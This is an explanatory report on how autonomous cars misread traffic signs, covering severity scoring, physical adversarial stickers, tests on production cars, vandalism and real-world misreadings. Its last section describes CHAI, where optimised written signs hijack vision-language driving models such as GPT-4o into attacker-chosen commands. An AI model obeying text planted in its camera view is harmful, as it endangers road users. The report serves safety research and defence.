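The main reason for thinking that cross-category alterations are more dangerous is that they can make a car skip a manoeuvre altogether. A car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit enters a junction where other drivers expect it to wait, whereas one that reads a 30 limit as 80 still obeys a speed limit, though the wrong one. Zimmer and colleagues make a similar argument, calling a stop sign misread as a 50 limit, or the reverse, a greater safety hazard than a mere disruption of service.

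They compare a misreading the attacker chose with one the attacker couldn't control, so their argument doesn't show that a missed stop sign is worse than a 30 read as 80. Deciding which is worse requires a score for each specific mistake.

### A score for every pair of signs

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, used an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways a system can fail, then rate each failure by its probability, its severity and the chance of detecting it before it does harm. Gao and colleagues left out detection because sign recognition works in real time, so they calculate risk as probability times severity.

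For severity they drew up a severity matrix, a table that scores the harm of reading each true sign as each other sign. It has three levels:

- Level 0 poses no safety risk, such as a pedestrian crossing sign read as a school crossing.
- Level 1 has minor effects and is unlikely to cause an accident.
- Level 2 could lead to a serious accident, such as a 30 limit read as 80.

The examples for levels 0 and 2 both stay within a category, so the category alone says little about the harm. Some of the scores for the German signs in GTSRB are:

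| Misreading | Category | Severity level |
|---|---|---|
| 60 limit read as 120, or the reverse | same | 2 |
| 60 or 120 limit read as stop, or the reverse | different | 2 |
| 60 or 120 limit read as danger, or the reverse | different | 1 |
| 60 or 120 limit read as "go right" | different | 1 |
| "Go right" read as a 60 or 120 limit | different | 0 |
| Stop read as danger or "go right", or the reverse | different | 0 |

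The zero in the last row is hard to defend, because a car that reads "stop" as "go right" may turn onto the main road without waiting, which is much the same failure as reading the sign as a speed limit. Gao and colleagues also made a matrix for ArTS, a dataset of Arabic signs with 24 classes, and there they assign level 1 to a stop sign read as a direction sign.

The figures below are averages, within and across categories, of the severity levels that Gao and colleagues assigned in the Arabic matrix, with every pair of signs counting equally.

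| True sign | Reported sign | Number of pairs | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Another speed limit | 30 | 1.67 |
| Speed limit | Any other sign | 108 | 1.06 |
| Stop | Speed limit | 6 | 2.00 |
| Stop | Any other sign | 17 | 1.00 |

For a speed limit sign, then, a misreading within the category is worse on average than one across categories. Most cross-category misreadings of a speed limit get level 1, and only "stop" gets level 2. Over the whole matrix, the averages are similar, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 within categories and 0.7 to 0.8 across them, depending on whether a few signs, such as "left turn", count as warnings or orders.

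Misreadings within a category can be severe for signs other than speed limits. "Front or right" read as "front or left" also gets level 2, presumably because the car could turn into a road it must not enter.

### Voting by severity

Gao and colleagues used the matrix to combine three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They gave level 1 errors a score of 1 and level 2 errors a score of 10, while level 0 errors scored nothing. With $P_{ij}$ as the share of test images that show sign $i$ and that the classifier reads as sign $j$, and $S_{ij}$ as the score for that mistake,

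$$\text{risk}=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}S_{ij},\qquad \text{safety}=\frac{1}{1+\text{risk}}.$$

EfficientNetB0, for example, made 17 level 2 errors and 27 level 1 errors on 6,315 GTSRB images. Its risk was (170 + 27) / 6,315, or 0.031, and its safety score was 97.0%.

Each classifier then got a weight inversely proportional to its risk, which was measured on a separate half of the test images. The weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0. In weighted soft voting, the computer multiplies each classifier's probabilities by its weight, adds up the results for each sign and picks the sign with the highest total.

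| System | Accuracy | Safety score | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 91.26% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 96.02% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 96.98% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 96.69% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft vote, weights from risk | 98.40% | 97.92% | 11 | 24 |
| Soft vote, weights from GPT-4o | 98.50% | 97.35% | 13 | 42 |

The last row comes from a side experiment in which the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to choose the weights. The version with those weights was slightly more accurate but made more of the harmful errors, so the most accurate system wasn't the safest. The differences are small, though, as the risk-based vote made only six fewer level 2 errors than the best single classifier.

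The researchers also attacked the images digitally, using untargeted projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the pixels in many small steps. With the smaller of two limits on the pixel changes, AlexNet's accuracy on GTSRB fell to 46.90% and it made 539 level 2 errors. The weighted soft vote kept 62.20% accuracy and made 48 level 2 errors. A majority vote made 338, partly because the system fell back on AlexNet, the weakest classifier, whenever all three disagreed.

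AlexNet is a weak baseline. EfficientNetB0 appears to have held more than half the voting weight, so it would always decide a hard vote, where each classifier puts its full weight behind one class. Under the same attack, the hard vote made 62 level 2 errors, 14 more than the soft vote, which combines the classifiers' probabilities. EfficientNetB0 made 118 when the researchers attacked it alone, so they apparently used different attacked images for that test.

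Even those 118 were only about 4% of its roughly 2,800 misreadings, so the untargeted attack mostly produced errors rated mild or harmless in the matrix. A targeted attack could still be dangerous, because the attacker can look for a level 2 pair and aim for it. On the Arabic signs, the weighted soft vote made no level 2 errors on clean images and 15 under the same untargeted attack, compared with 69 for AlexNet under that attack.

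### Misreadings priced in euros

In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) scored misreadings of ten German signs in thousands of euros, using estimates of what traffic violations cost, including fines and vehicle damage. They consider reading a 30 mph limit as a stop sign more dangerous than reading it as 15 mph, which supports the claim that crossing categories is worse. But they also rate reading a speed limit as a stop sign as costlier than reading it as a construction sign, so costs also differ among misreadings that cross categories.

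The scheme judges the danger of a misreading by the action each sign requires. A construction sign and two other signs all require the car to go slowly and carefully, so mistaking one for another poses little danger.

The system picks the sign with the lowest risk instead of the highest probability. It measures risk by conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the worst outcomes, here the worst 10%. Suppose, with invented figures, that a blurred sign has a 93% chance of being a speed limit sign and a 7% chance of being a stop sign. Driving through a stop sign costs €40,000 on average, and stopping at a speed limit sign costs €8,000.

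If the car treats the sign as a speed limit, it runs a stop sign in seven-tenths of the worst 10% of outcomes and nothing happens in the rest, so those outcomes cost an average of €28,000. If it treats the sign as a stop sign, the worst 10% all cost €8,000. The car therefore stops, although the sign is very probably a speed limit.

In tests on noisy and low-resolution images, this rule raised the share of correct actions by nearly 20%. With very poor images it often chose the construction sign, because driving slowly is safest when the camera can't make out the sign. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks. An attack pattern that gives the wrong sign a probability close to 1 leaves almost no uncertainty for the rule to act on.

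Mori and colleagues built a tree of classes for objects on the road and concluded that distances in it capture the severity of a mistake only "to a limited degree". This qualifies a more general form of the claim about categories, that a mistake gets worse the further apart two things lie in such a tree. Distance is also the same in both directions, whereas mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child. Their tree doesn't separate the types of traffic sign, so the finding applies to signs only by analogy.

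### A 30 limit read as 80

The danger of a wrong speed limit follows from the physics of braking. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 80 km/h has $(80/30)^2$, or 7.1, times the energy it has at 30. Its stopping distance is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 7 m/s², typical of hard braking on a dry road, the car needs 13.3 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 57.5 metres from 80.

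If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car at 30 stops with more than 6 metres to spare. The car at 80 travels 22 metres before it begins to brake, so it hits the pedestrian at full speed.

The same formula can test the severity levels in the Arabic matrix:

| True limit | Reported limit | Severity level | Energy multiplied by | Extra stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2 | 2.3 | 16.6 m |
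| 60 | 80 | 1 | 1.8 | 21.0 m |
| 30 | 80 | 2 | 7.1 | 44.2 m |

Gao and colleagues give level 1 to confusions between neighbouring speed limits and level 2 to confusions between all others. The Arabic dataset has a 50 sign but no 70 sign, so misreading 40 as 60 is level 2 and misreading 60 as 80 is level 1, even though the latter adds more stopping distance. Roads with a limit of 40 may have more pedestrians, which would justify a higher level there, but the matrix contains no information about the road.

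The calculation also assumes that the car reaches the wrong speed. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² takes about 7 seconds and 106 metres to get from 30 to 80 km/h, and it may come to a bend, a queue or the next sign before then.

### A missed stop sign

A car that misses a stop sign can be dangerous even if it doesn't speed up. Campbell, Smith and Najm (2004), in *Analysis of Fatal Crashes Due to Signal and Stop Sign Violations*, studied American crash records from 1999 and 2000 for the US Department of Transportation. Of the 13,627 vehicles they counted in fatal crashes at stop signs, 21% had failed to obey the sign and 23% had failed to yield the right of way.

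The first group, about 2,900 vehicles in two years, is the closest match to a car that misreads the sign. Many drivers in the second group may have seen the sign and stopped, then pulled out in front of someone.

More recent figures cover junctions in general. According to *About Intersection Safety*, a page by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), 42,514 people died on American roads in 2022, 12,036 of them in crashes involving a junction. Of those 12,036 deaths, 4,204 involved a junction with traffic lights. An older FHWA table, *Unsignalized Intersections*, shows that 5,986 of the 8,661 junction deaths in 2014 happened at junctions without lights, which include those with yield signs and those with no signs at all.

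How well people see the sign seems to affect the number of crashes. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimates in a briefing that a basic set of better signs and markings could reduce crashes at stop-controlled junctions by 30%.

These records show that running a stop sign can kill, but not how risky it is to do once, because nobody counts the times when a driver runs a sign and nothing happens. That risk depends heavily on traffic. Suppose a car crossing a main road blocks the path of other vehicles for 1.5 seconds, those vehicles arrive at random, and nobody brakes or swerves. The chance of a collision is then about 1% if a vehicle comes every two minutes on average, 7% if one comes every 20 seconds, and 26% if one comes every 5 seconds.

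Missing a stop sign on a busy road is extremely dangerous, probably more so than most misread speed limits. On an empty country lane, it may be less dangerous than driving at 80 past a school.

### Does the car actually run the sign?

The estimate above starts with a car that fails to stop, which requires more than a camera missing the sign in most frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this difference using attacks that hide stop signs from detectors. They printed signs from earlier research, filmed them from the roadside at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often each of four detectors found them.

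They then fed those detection rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car had software to track objects, plan its route and control its speed, and it drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. They ran each attack ten times at each speed and counted a run as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

The best of the five attacks hid the sign in 71.2% of frames overall, but none of the five caused a violation. They worked well from far away, but closer in, the detectors usually found the sign again while there was still room to stop. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake, and the detector still found one attacked sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracking software also keeps a sign on record for several frames after the detector loses it, so brief gaps in detection didn't matter.

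Stop signs are still vulnerable. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns to account for how a car brakes and tracks signs, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average. Against the detector YOLO v5, the redesigned pattern caused violations in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, when it is smaller in the image and easier to hide.

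The car's braking settings also mattered. In one set of runs at 35 mph, an older pattern caused violations 20% of the time when the car braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², but never when it could brake at 6 m/s².

The simulation measured cars crossing a line with no other traffic, so it doesn't show how many crashes would follow. It also tested hidden signs rather than misread ones. A stop sign that the car reads as a speed limit should have a similar effect if the misreading lasts through the same stretch of road, and it could also make the car speed up.

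*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) uses separate tests of success for stop signs and speed limit signs because their timing differs. It requires a system to show a stop sign before the car passes it, but a speed limit only at the moment of passing.

### Mistakes that slow the car down

A severity matrix can give a misreading and its reverse the same level, as the German one does for reading 60 as 120 and 120 as 60. But the two mistakes cause different accidents. A car that reads 30 as 80 endangers whatever is ahead of it, while a car that reads 80 as 30 mainly endangers itself and whoever is behind.

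Suppose a car doing 80 km/h brakes hard to 30 km/h because of a misread sign, and another car is following two seconds (44 metres) behind. If the second driver reacts after 1 second and brakes just as hard, the gap shrinks by 14 metres and the cars don't collide. They collide only if the driver takes more than 3.2 seconds to react, or more than 1.6 seconds at half the following distance. A cruise control that slows gently would give the driver behind more time.

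Reading 80 as 30 is usually less dangerous than reading 30 as 80, except in dense, fast traffic. A map doesn't necessarily stop the car from slowing down. Zimmer and colleagues expect that a car will probably brake if it sees a 20 km/h sign where its map gives a limit of 80.

A false stop sign on a fast road is more extreme, because the car stops completely where nobody expects it. Ma and colleagues simulated this with their DiffSign posters, counting a trial as a success if the car stopped. DiffSign worked consistently from up to 30 metres away, compared with about 15 metres for the older SIB attack, and the researchers attribute most of its better results to this longer range. A car that detects a false sign too late will pass it before it can stop.

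### Who can still prevent the crash

ISO 26262, the carmakers' safety standard, rates a hazard by how severe it is, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether anyone can still control the car. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) apply the standard to neural networks in self-driving cars in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They put misreadings caused by an attacker in the worst class for control, because a car at automation level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on.

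The kind of misreading affects how much time a human driver has to react. A car takes several seconds to speed up from 30 to 80 km/h, during which the driver can feel the acceleration, see the new limit on the dashboard and brake, as McAfee's driver did.

A missed stop sign leaves the driver much less time. A car travelling at 50 km/h would start braking about 48 metres before the line if it braked gently, at 2 m/s². A driver who needs 1 second to react and then brakes hard must notice the problem at least 28 metres before the line. That leaves 20 metres, or about 1.5 seconds, to realise that the car isn't slowing down. This short time is a better argument that cross-category alterations are dangerous than the difference between the signs' instructions.

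Automatic emergency braking can help when a sign is misread because it reacts to the obstacle, but it is less effective at high speed. A car travelling at 80 km/h would still hit the pedestrian 20 metres ahead at about 53 km/h, even if it began braking at once. A car that runs a stop sign at 50 km/h and starts braking 10 metres from a crossing vehicle would hit it at about 26 km/h, provided the system detects something coming from the side in time.

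Whether the driver notices also depends on how plausible the wrong reading is. A 30 read as 40 looks far less odd than a 35 read as 85, so the car might keep to the wrong limit for the whole street. Gao and colleagues dropped the chance of detection from their formula, so their matrix gives a 30 read as 80 the same level whether or not a driver is there to see it.

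## Do altered signs fool cars that are on sale?

Altered signs have fooled production cars, but most published attacks fail when researchers try them on a wider range of models. McAfee's tape and Harman's grey patterns each worked on a production car. Those tests, like the one by Jia and colleagues, involved a single model or a single type of camera, so they couldn't show whether the same sign would fool other cars.

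*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports a broader test. A team based mainly at the University of California, Irvine, borrowed or rented four recent cars and drove them towards signs altered using attacks from three earlier papers. Two of the 30 combinations they tried worked.

### Four cars and three attacks

The team tested four cars, which they call C1 to C4. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models, one of which they did not test: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limit signs, and C2 recognised both, so the team had five functions to attack.

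All three attacks were hiding attacks, which the team chose because they disable the function completely. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about attacks that make a car read one sign as another.

The attacks were a version of RP2 for detectors, the hiding version of SIB, and the hiding attack by Jia and colleagues. The Irvine researchers rebuilt all three because none of the original teams had released their code. On the detectors used in the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 attack succeeded 60.5% of the time (the published rate was 63.5%), the SIB attack 84.5% (published 60.5%), and the attack by Jia and colleagues 98.7% (published 98.8%).

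The tests were black-box, so the researchers computed each pattern against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars' systems. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions make 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph, with three runs per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a 25 mph limit sign at the moment of passing it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs in every run, and the cars could not have relied on map data, because the signs stood on the roof only for the test.

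Both successes were against C2's stop sign function. The RP2 pattern computed on Faster R-CNN and the SIB pattern computed on YOLO v5 each worked in all three runs. Both attacks failed against C2 when the team swapped the detectors used to compute the patterns. No attack worked on C2's speed limit function or C1's stop sign function.

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for transfer to detectors not used to compute the patterns. The original rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 fooled a car despite having the lowest original rate, 18.9%, while the attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest, 89.8%, and fooled none of the four cars.

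Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination. A pattern that works 40% of the time would fail three times in a row about one time in five, so a few of the 28 failures may be attacks that work occasionally. The team reply that each run contains many chances for the result to vary, and it never did. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one they didn't test.

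### A car that keeps the sign

While looking for a reason for the failures, the team found that most of the cars use spatial memorisation. Once the camera detects a sign, the system stores the sign's type and position and keeps that record until the car passes the position, even if the camera never detects the sign again.

The cars use the record differently for each kind of sign. C2 shows a stop sign from when it detects one until the car has passed it. C2, C3 and C4 show a new speed limit only when the car is halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the limit doesn't apply before then.

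To test the design, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, then removed the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past where the sign had been. Ordinary tracking software drops a lost object after about three seconds at most. The table shows the result alongside the attack results.

| Car | Function | Combinations that hid the sign | Sign kept for 60 seconds |
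|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop sign | 0 of 6 | never |
| C2 | Stop sign | 2 of 6 | every time |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | every time |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | every time |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | every time |

The team suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly, but the table gives this only mixed support. C1 had no such memory and still resisted all six attacks, while the only function that any attack defeated did have it. Something else must have protected C1, perhaps a detector that has little in common with the two public ones. The team's calculations support their explanation better.

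### Why hiding a sign is harder than inventing one

In a hypothetical example, a car travels at 10 metres a second (36 km/h), its camera can read a sign from 40 metres away, and its system needs one second to store what it reads. The car then has four chances to store the sign as it approaches, one in each 10-metre stretch.

A hiding attack succeeds only if the car misses the sign in all four stretches. For an attack that works 90% of the time in each of the first three stretches and 50% of the time in the last, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. Its average across the stretches is 80%, which would look strong in a paper.

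An appearing attack needs to work in only one stretch. If it works 10% of the time in each of the first three stretches and 50% in the last, its average is 20%. It fails in all four stretches 36% of the time, so it succeeds in 64% of drives. That is nearly twice the rate of the previous attack, whose average was four times as high.

The team's two metrics generalise this calculation:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_{HA}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{AA}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

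SysHA and SysAA are the success rates of a hiding attack and an appearing attack against the whole system. The researchers divide the detection distance $d$ into $n$ equal stretches and measure $f^{\,i}$, the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack works. The car's speed is $v$, and $t$ is the shortest time in which it can store a sign. The exponent is the number of chances the car has to store the sign in each stretch, which in the example is 40 / (4 × 10 × 1), or 1.

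If the car needed only half a second to store a sign, the exponent would be 2, and the hiding attack would succeed in 13% of drives instead of 36%. If the car went twice as fast but still needed a full second, the exponent would be 0.5, and the attack would succeed in 60% of drives.

That second case matters for the rooftop tests. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and less than four at 30 mph. The cars on the roof had roughly six times as many chances to read the sign as they would have had on a street, so some attacks that failed there might work better on a street.

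Multiplying the rates also assumes that the results on each stretch are independent. If the light that spoils an attack at 30 metres tends to spoil it at 20 metres too, failures cluster in the same drives. In the example, clustering could raise the hiding attack's success rate to as much as 50% and lower the appearing attack's to as little as 50%.

### From frames to drives

The team applied the metrics to printed stop signs they filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The white-box rows below use the detector each attack was designed for, and the black-box row averages all three attacks over six other detectors.

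| Hiding attack | Access to the detector | Success per frame | Calculated success per drive (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of the three | black-box | 39.1% | 12.6% |

A hiding attack can fail if it works poorly over just one stretch of the car's approach. The attack by Jia and colleagues hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car would almost certainly have detected and stored it. The team blames spatial memorisation mainly because the black-box average of 12.6% is much closer to the 6.7% measured on the cars than the original papers' 51.6% was.

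The figures in the last column depend heavily on $t$, though. The team averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over storing times from a twentieth of a second to one second. They never showed a sign to the real cars for less than one second, so we don't know how much faster the cars can store one. If the cars need the full second, the same formula gives SIB a success rate of about 70% at 30 mph, well above the 45.1% in the table.

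For appearing attacks, the correction raises the success rate instead of lowering it. In the white-box test, SIB's appearing attack worked in about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but its calculated success per drive was 87.6%. On the six other detectors, the calculated figure was 64.2%. When both attacks have the same success rate in every stretch, the appearing attack always does at least as well per drive. For example, if the car has five chances to store the sign and each attack has a 50% success rate at each chance, hiding succeeds in 3.1% of drives and appearing in 96.9%.

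Raising an attack's success per frame is also less worthwhile when the attack already succeeds on nearly every drive. One published refinement raised an appearing attack's success per frame by more than 20 percentage points, but the attack's calculated success per drive rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

A press release from UC Irvine (2025) quotes the lead author, Ningfei Wang, as saying that spatial memorisation made it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign. The release also describes nonexistent signs appearing to some vehicles, but this goes beyond the experiments. The team tested only hiding attacks on cars, and its figures for appearing attacks come from public detectors. Ma and colleagues later made cars from two brands report false signs, with a 97% success rate, so the prediction that cars can be made to detect nonexistent signs looks sound.

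### What an altered sign has to achieve

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* leaves misread signs to future work, but notes that the outcome would depend on whether a later reading replaces a stored one. If it doesn't, the readings made farthest from the sign decide the result. If it does, the readings made nearest the sign decide it for a speed limit, while for a stop sign the driver might see the right and wrong signs alternately or together.

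The team didn't measure either kind of alteration on a car, so applying this to them takes some inference. Suppose that, over the same four-stretch approach, the camera reads a stop sign as an 80 limit 90% of the time in the first three stretches and 50% of the time in the last, and reads it correctly the rest of the time.

A cross-category alteration like this has to make the car miss the true sign and read a false one. The car will read "80" at least once in 99.95% of drives, but making it miss the stop sign is the same task as hiding the sign, which succeeds in only 36% of drives. If the car stores stop signs and speed limits separately, which seems likely given that C2 displays them at different times, most drives would end with both in memory. The car would then pick up a wrong limit but should still stop.

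When a car reads an altered 30 sign sometimes as 30 and sometimes as 80, it can keep only one reading as the current limit. The alteration therefore has to work only once, when the car sets that limit. The table compares the cases at the same misreading rates.

| Alteration | How the car stores readings | Stretch that matters | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign read as 80 limit | stop signs and limits separately | all four | 36% |
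| 30 limit read as 80 | first reading stays | the farthest | 90% |
| 30 limit read as 80 | latest reading replaces it | the nearest | 50% |
| 30 limit read as stop | stop signs and limits separately | any one | 99.95% |

The chance in the first row can't exceed the chance in the second or third, whatever figures are used, because a product of probabilities is never larger than the smallest of them. So for equal success per frame, spatial memorisation makes it harder to get rid of a stop sign than to swap one speed limit for another, regardless of how similar the signs look. Where the pattern works best determines which of the two storage rules for speed limits favours the attacker.

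The last row also crosses categories and is the easiest, because a false stop sign works like an appearing attack. The difficulty depends on whether the attack has to make the car miss a sign it would otherwise obey. A car that recognises only stop signs and speed limits would probably ignore a 30 limit sign that it misread as "no vehicles". To keep the car from registering the 30, the alteration would again have to work in all four stretches.

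Patterns that work only at certain distances would fool some cars but not others. The pattern that Jia and colleagues used to make a 40 sign read as 60 worked in 3% of frames beyond 25 metres, so it would rarely fool a car that kept its first reading.

### Damage on ordinary roads

Vandals alter far more signs than researchers do. *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers* (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, 2017) reports the Utah survey of 97,314 signs, which found that about one in 65 had been vandalised. In 2012, a vehicle with cameras and lidar covered more than 6,000 miles of state roads and interstates, and an operator then checked the daytime photographs for damage.

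Of the 1,500 vandalised signs, 53% were warning signs, including the 30% that marked turns and curves. Only 32 were stop or yield signs and 106 regulated speed, or about one such sign for every 43 miles of road. Vandals had damaged 2.5% of signs mounted 5 to 7 feet above the road, but only 0.1% of those above 10 feet.

Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019) gives a much higher figure for Iowa, one sign in ten each year. That figure also includes signs that people steal, bend or knock down, while the Utah survey recorded damage visible on signs still standing. Both counts combine bullet holes with stickers and paint. Neither measures how often a camera reads a different instruction from a defaced sign.

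Wear and weather damage signs too. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), a South Korean and German team with members at Seoul National University of Science and Technology (SeoulTech), studied whether such damage can mislead classifiers. For *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, which an IEEE journal published in May 2026, they trained an image generator on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The generator learned to add realistic rust, fading, cracks and dirt to a clean sign.

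The team then searched for damage that would cause an error. At each step the computer generated 30 variations, kept the one that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the true sign, and allowed larger changes if none had yet caused a misreading. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong reading counted as a success. Across eight classifiers, its average success rate was 91% on one set of images and 93% on another. The classifier also misread phone photos, taken indoors and outdoors, of a printed 50 speed limit sign that looked damaged.

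Awan (2026), in *SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness*, overstates this result by describing it as showing how naturally occurring damage can mislead recognition systems. The computer picked the damage for its effect on the classifier. On photographs of signs with real damage, an ordinary classifier was still right 90.1% of the time, and training on the generated damage raised this to 95.4%. Real wear does cause errors, but far less often than nine times in ten, and the study did not test a car.

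### Misread signs on public roads

Cars on public roads often get speed limits wrong even when no one has altered the sign. *Tesla Cybertruck Owner Reports That His Truck Incorrectly Read the 25 MPH* (Aregay, 2026) relays one owner's account of a truck that read a 25 mph limit as 55 and began to accelerate through a residential neighbourhood. If the account is right, this was a same-category misreading much like McAfee's, but without tape on the sign.

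A car can get the speed limit wrong even when its camera reads the sign correctly. In July 2026 a Belgian road-safety group, Johanna.be, drove a Tesla with the company's supervised self-driving system for about 400 km. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the screen showed that the car had recognised 30 km/h signs, yet it often gave the limit as 50. The car averaged 44 km/h in the 30 zones tested. Despite the headline, the camera seems to have read the signs correctly, and the error seems to have arisen in a later step.

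Some cars also fail to reject implausible speed limits. In *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*, Salisbury (2026) reports that cars in Thatcham's British road test displayed limits that don't exist in the UK, including 5, 15 and 100 mph.

Misplaced signs and things that resemble signs also cause errors. According to Auto.cz's *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů*, when speed assistance was new, cars picked up stickers on trailers, advertisements on billboards, and signs meant for other roads. These are accidental versions of an appearing attack, and in a car with spatial memorisation, a brief detection could be enough to cause an error.

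The official tests can miss such errors because a long stretch at one correct limit makes up for several missed signs. Success per frame is misleading for the same reason. According to Auto.cz, European approval requires a car to get the limit right for 90% of a drive of about 400 km. In Thatcham's test, the MG ZS got the limit right for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes in limit.

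No news report so far has described a crash caused by someone altering a sign to mislead a car. Such a crash could have gone unrecognized, because a small mark on a sign is easy to overlook afterward and investigators may have no reason to check what the camera read. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, gives one reason to expect few such crashes: a self-driving car that misses a stop sign will still sense crossing traffic and brake. This helps only if the car senses the traffic in time.

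Tampering with signs has killed people in ordinary cars. Iowa State University describes three teenagers in Florida who died when they drove into a junction in front of a truck. The stop sign that should have warned them was lying at the roadside. Among the seven states that kept records, vandalised or stolen signs accounted for an average of two deaths a year.

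## What changes when the car's AI can read words?

A sign classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels. Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. This kind of model isn't limited to a fixed list of signs, and it can read a placard or a shop front as well as a speed limit.

Reading words helps on real roads, where a worker may hold up a board with a message that isn't in any sign catalogue. But any text in view can then affect what the car does, including a poster with an instruction to turn left.

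Text can interfere with a model even if it isn't a command. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading words in a picture lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text that makes a robot's model reason for too long before it answers. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during each second of delay.

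### How CHAI chooses a sign

In *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for written signs that would make a vision-language model give a command of the attacker's choice. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. This targeted attack is black-box, in that the researchers used only the model's answers, but they assumed an attacker would know the system's standing instructions to the model.

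The search has two stages. In the first, a language model proposes short commands, and the computer adds each one to a set of photos and asks the target model what the vehicle should do. The results go back to the language model, which proposes more commands. In the second stage, the computer tries combinations of wording and colour, keeps the best and samples more like them. It is trying to maximise a simple count:

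$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i^{t}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the sign's wording and appearance, $g$ adds the sign to photo $I_i$, and $f$ is the model's answer to the question $p$. Each photo adds 1 to the count if the answer matches the attacker's target $y_i^t$. One sign has to work across many photos, because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture. Unlike the RP2 objective for stickers, this one has no penalty for visible marks, because the model has to read the sign.

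The appearance of the words still matters. In one example from UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), a one-word command had no effect, but the same word in different colours made the model tell the car to go, and the researchers don't know why.

Burbano and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than appearance, but their driving results support this only weakly. When the target command was "proceed", phrases from the first stage succeeded 66% of the time in plain colours. A random phrase from the same stage succeeded 58% of the time in optimised colours, and the full method succeeded 84% of the time.

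### Driving photos and a small robot car

The driving test used DriveLM, a system that gives a vision-language model images from six cameras and asks it a series of questions about what is around the car, what is likely to happen next and what the car should do. Burbano and colleagues ran it with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, which has public weights.

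The photos came from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded by a car in city traffic. The team picked scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision. They ran DriveLM eleven times on each unaltered photo and treated the most common answer as correct. With GPT-4o, the signs produced the attacker's command 81.8% of the time on the photos used to design them, and equally often on other photos.

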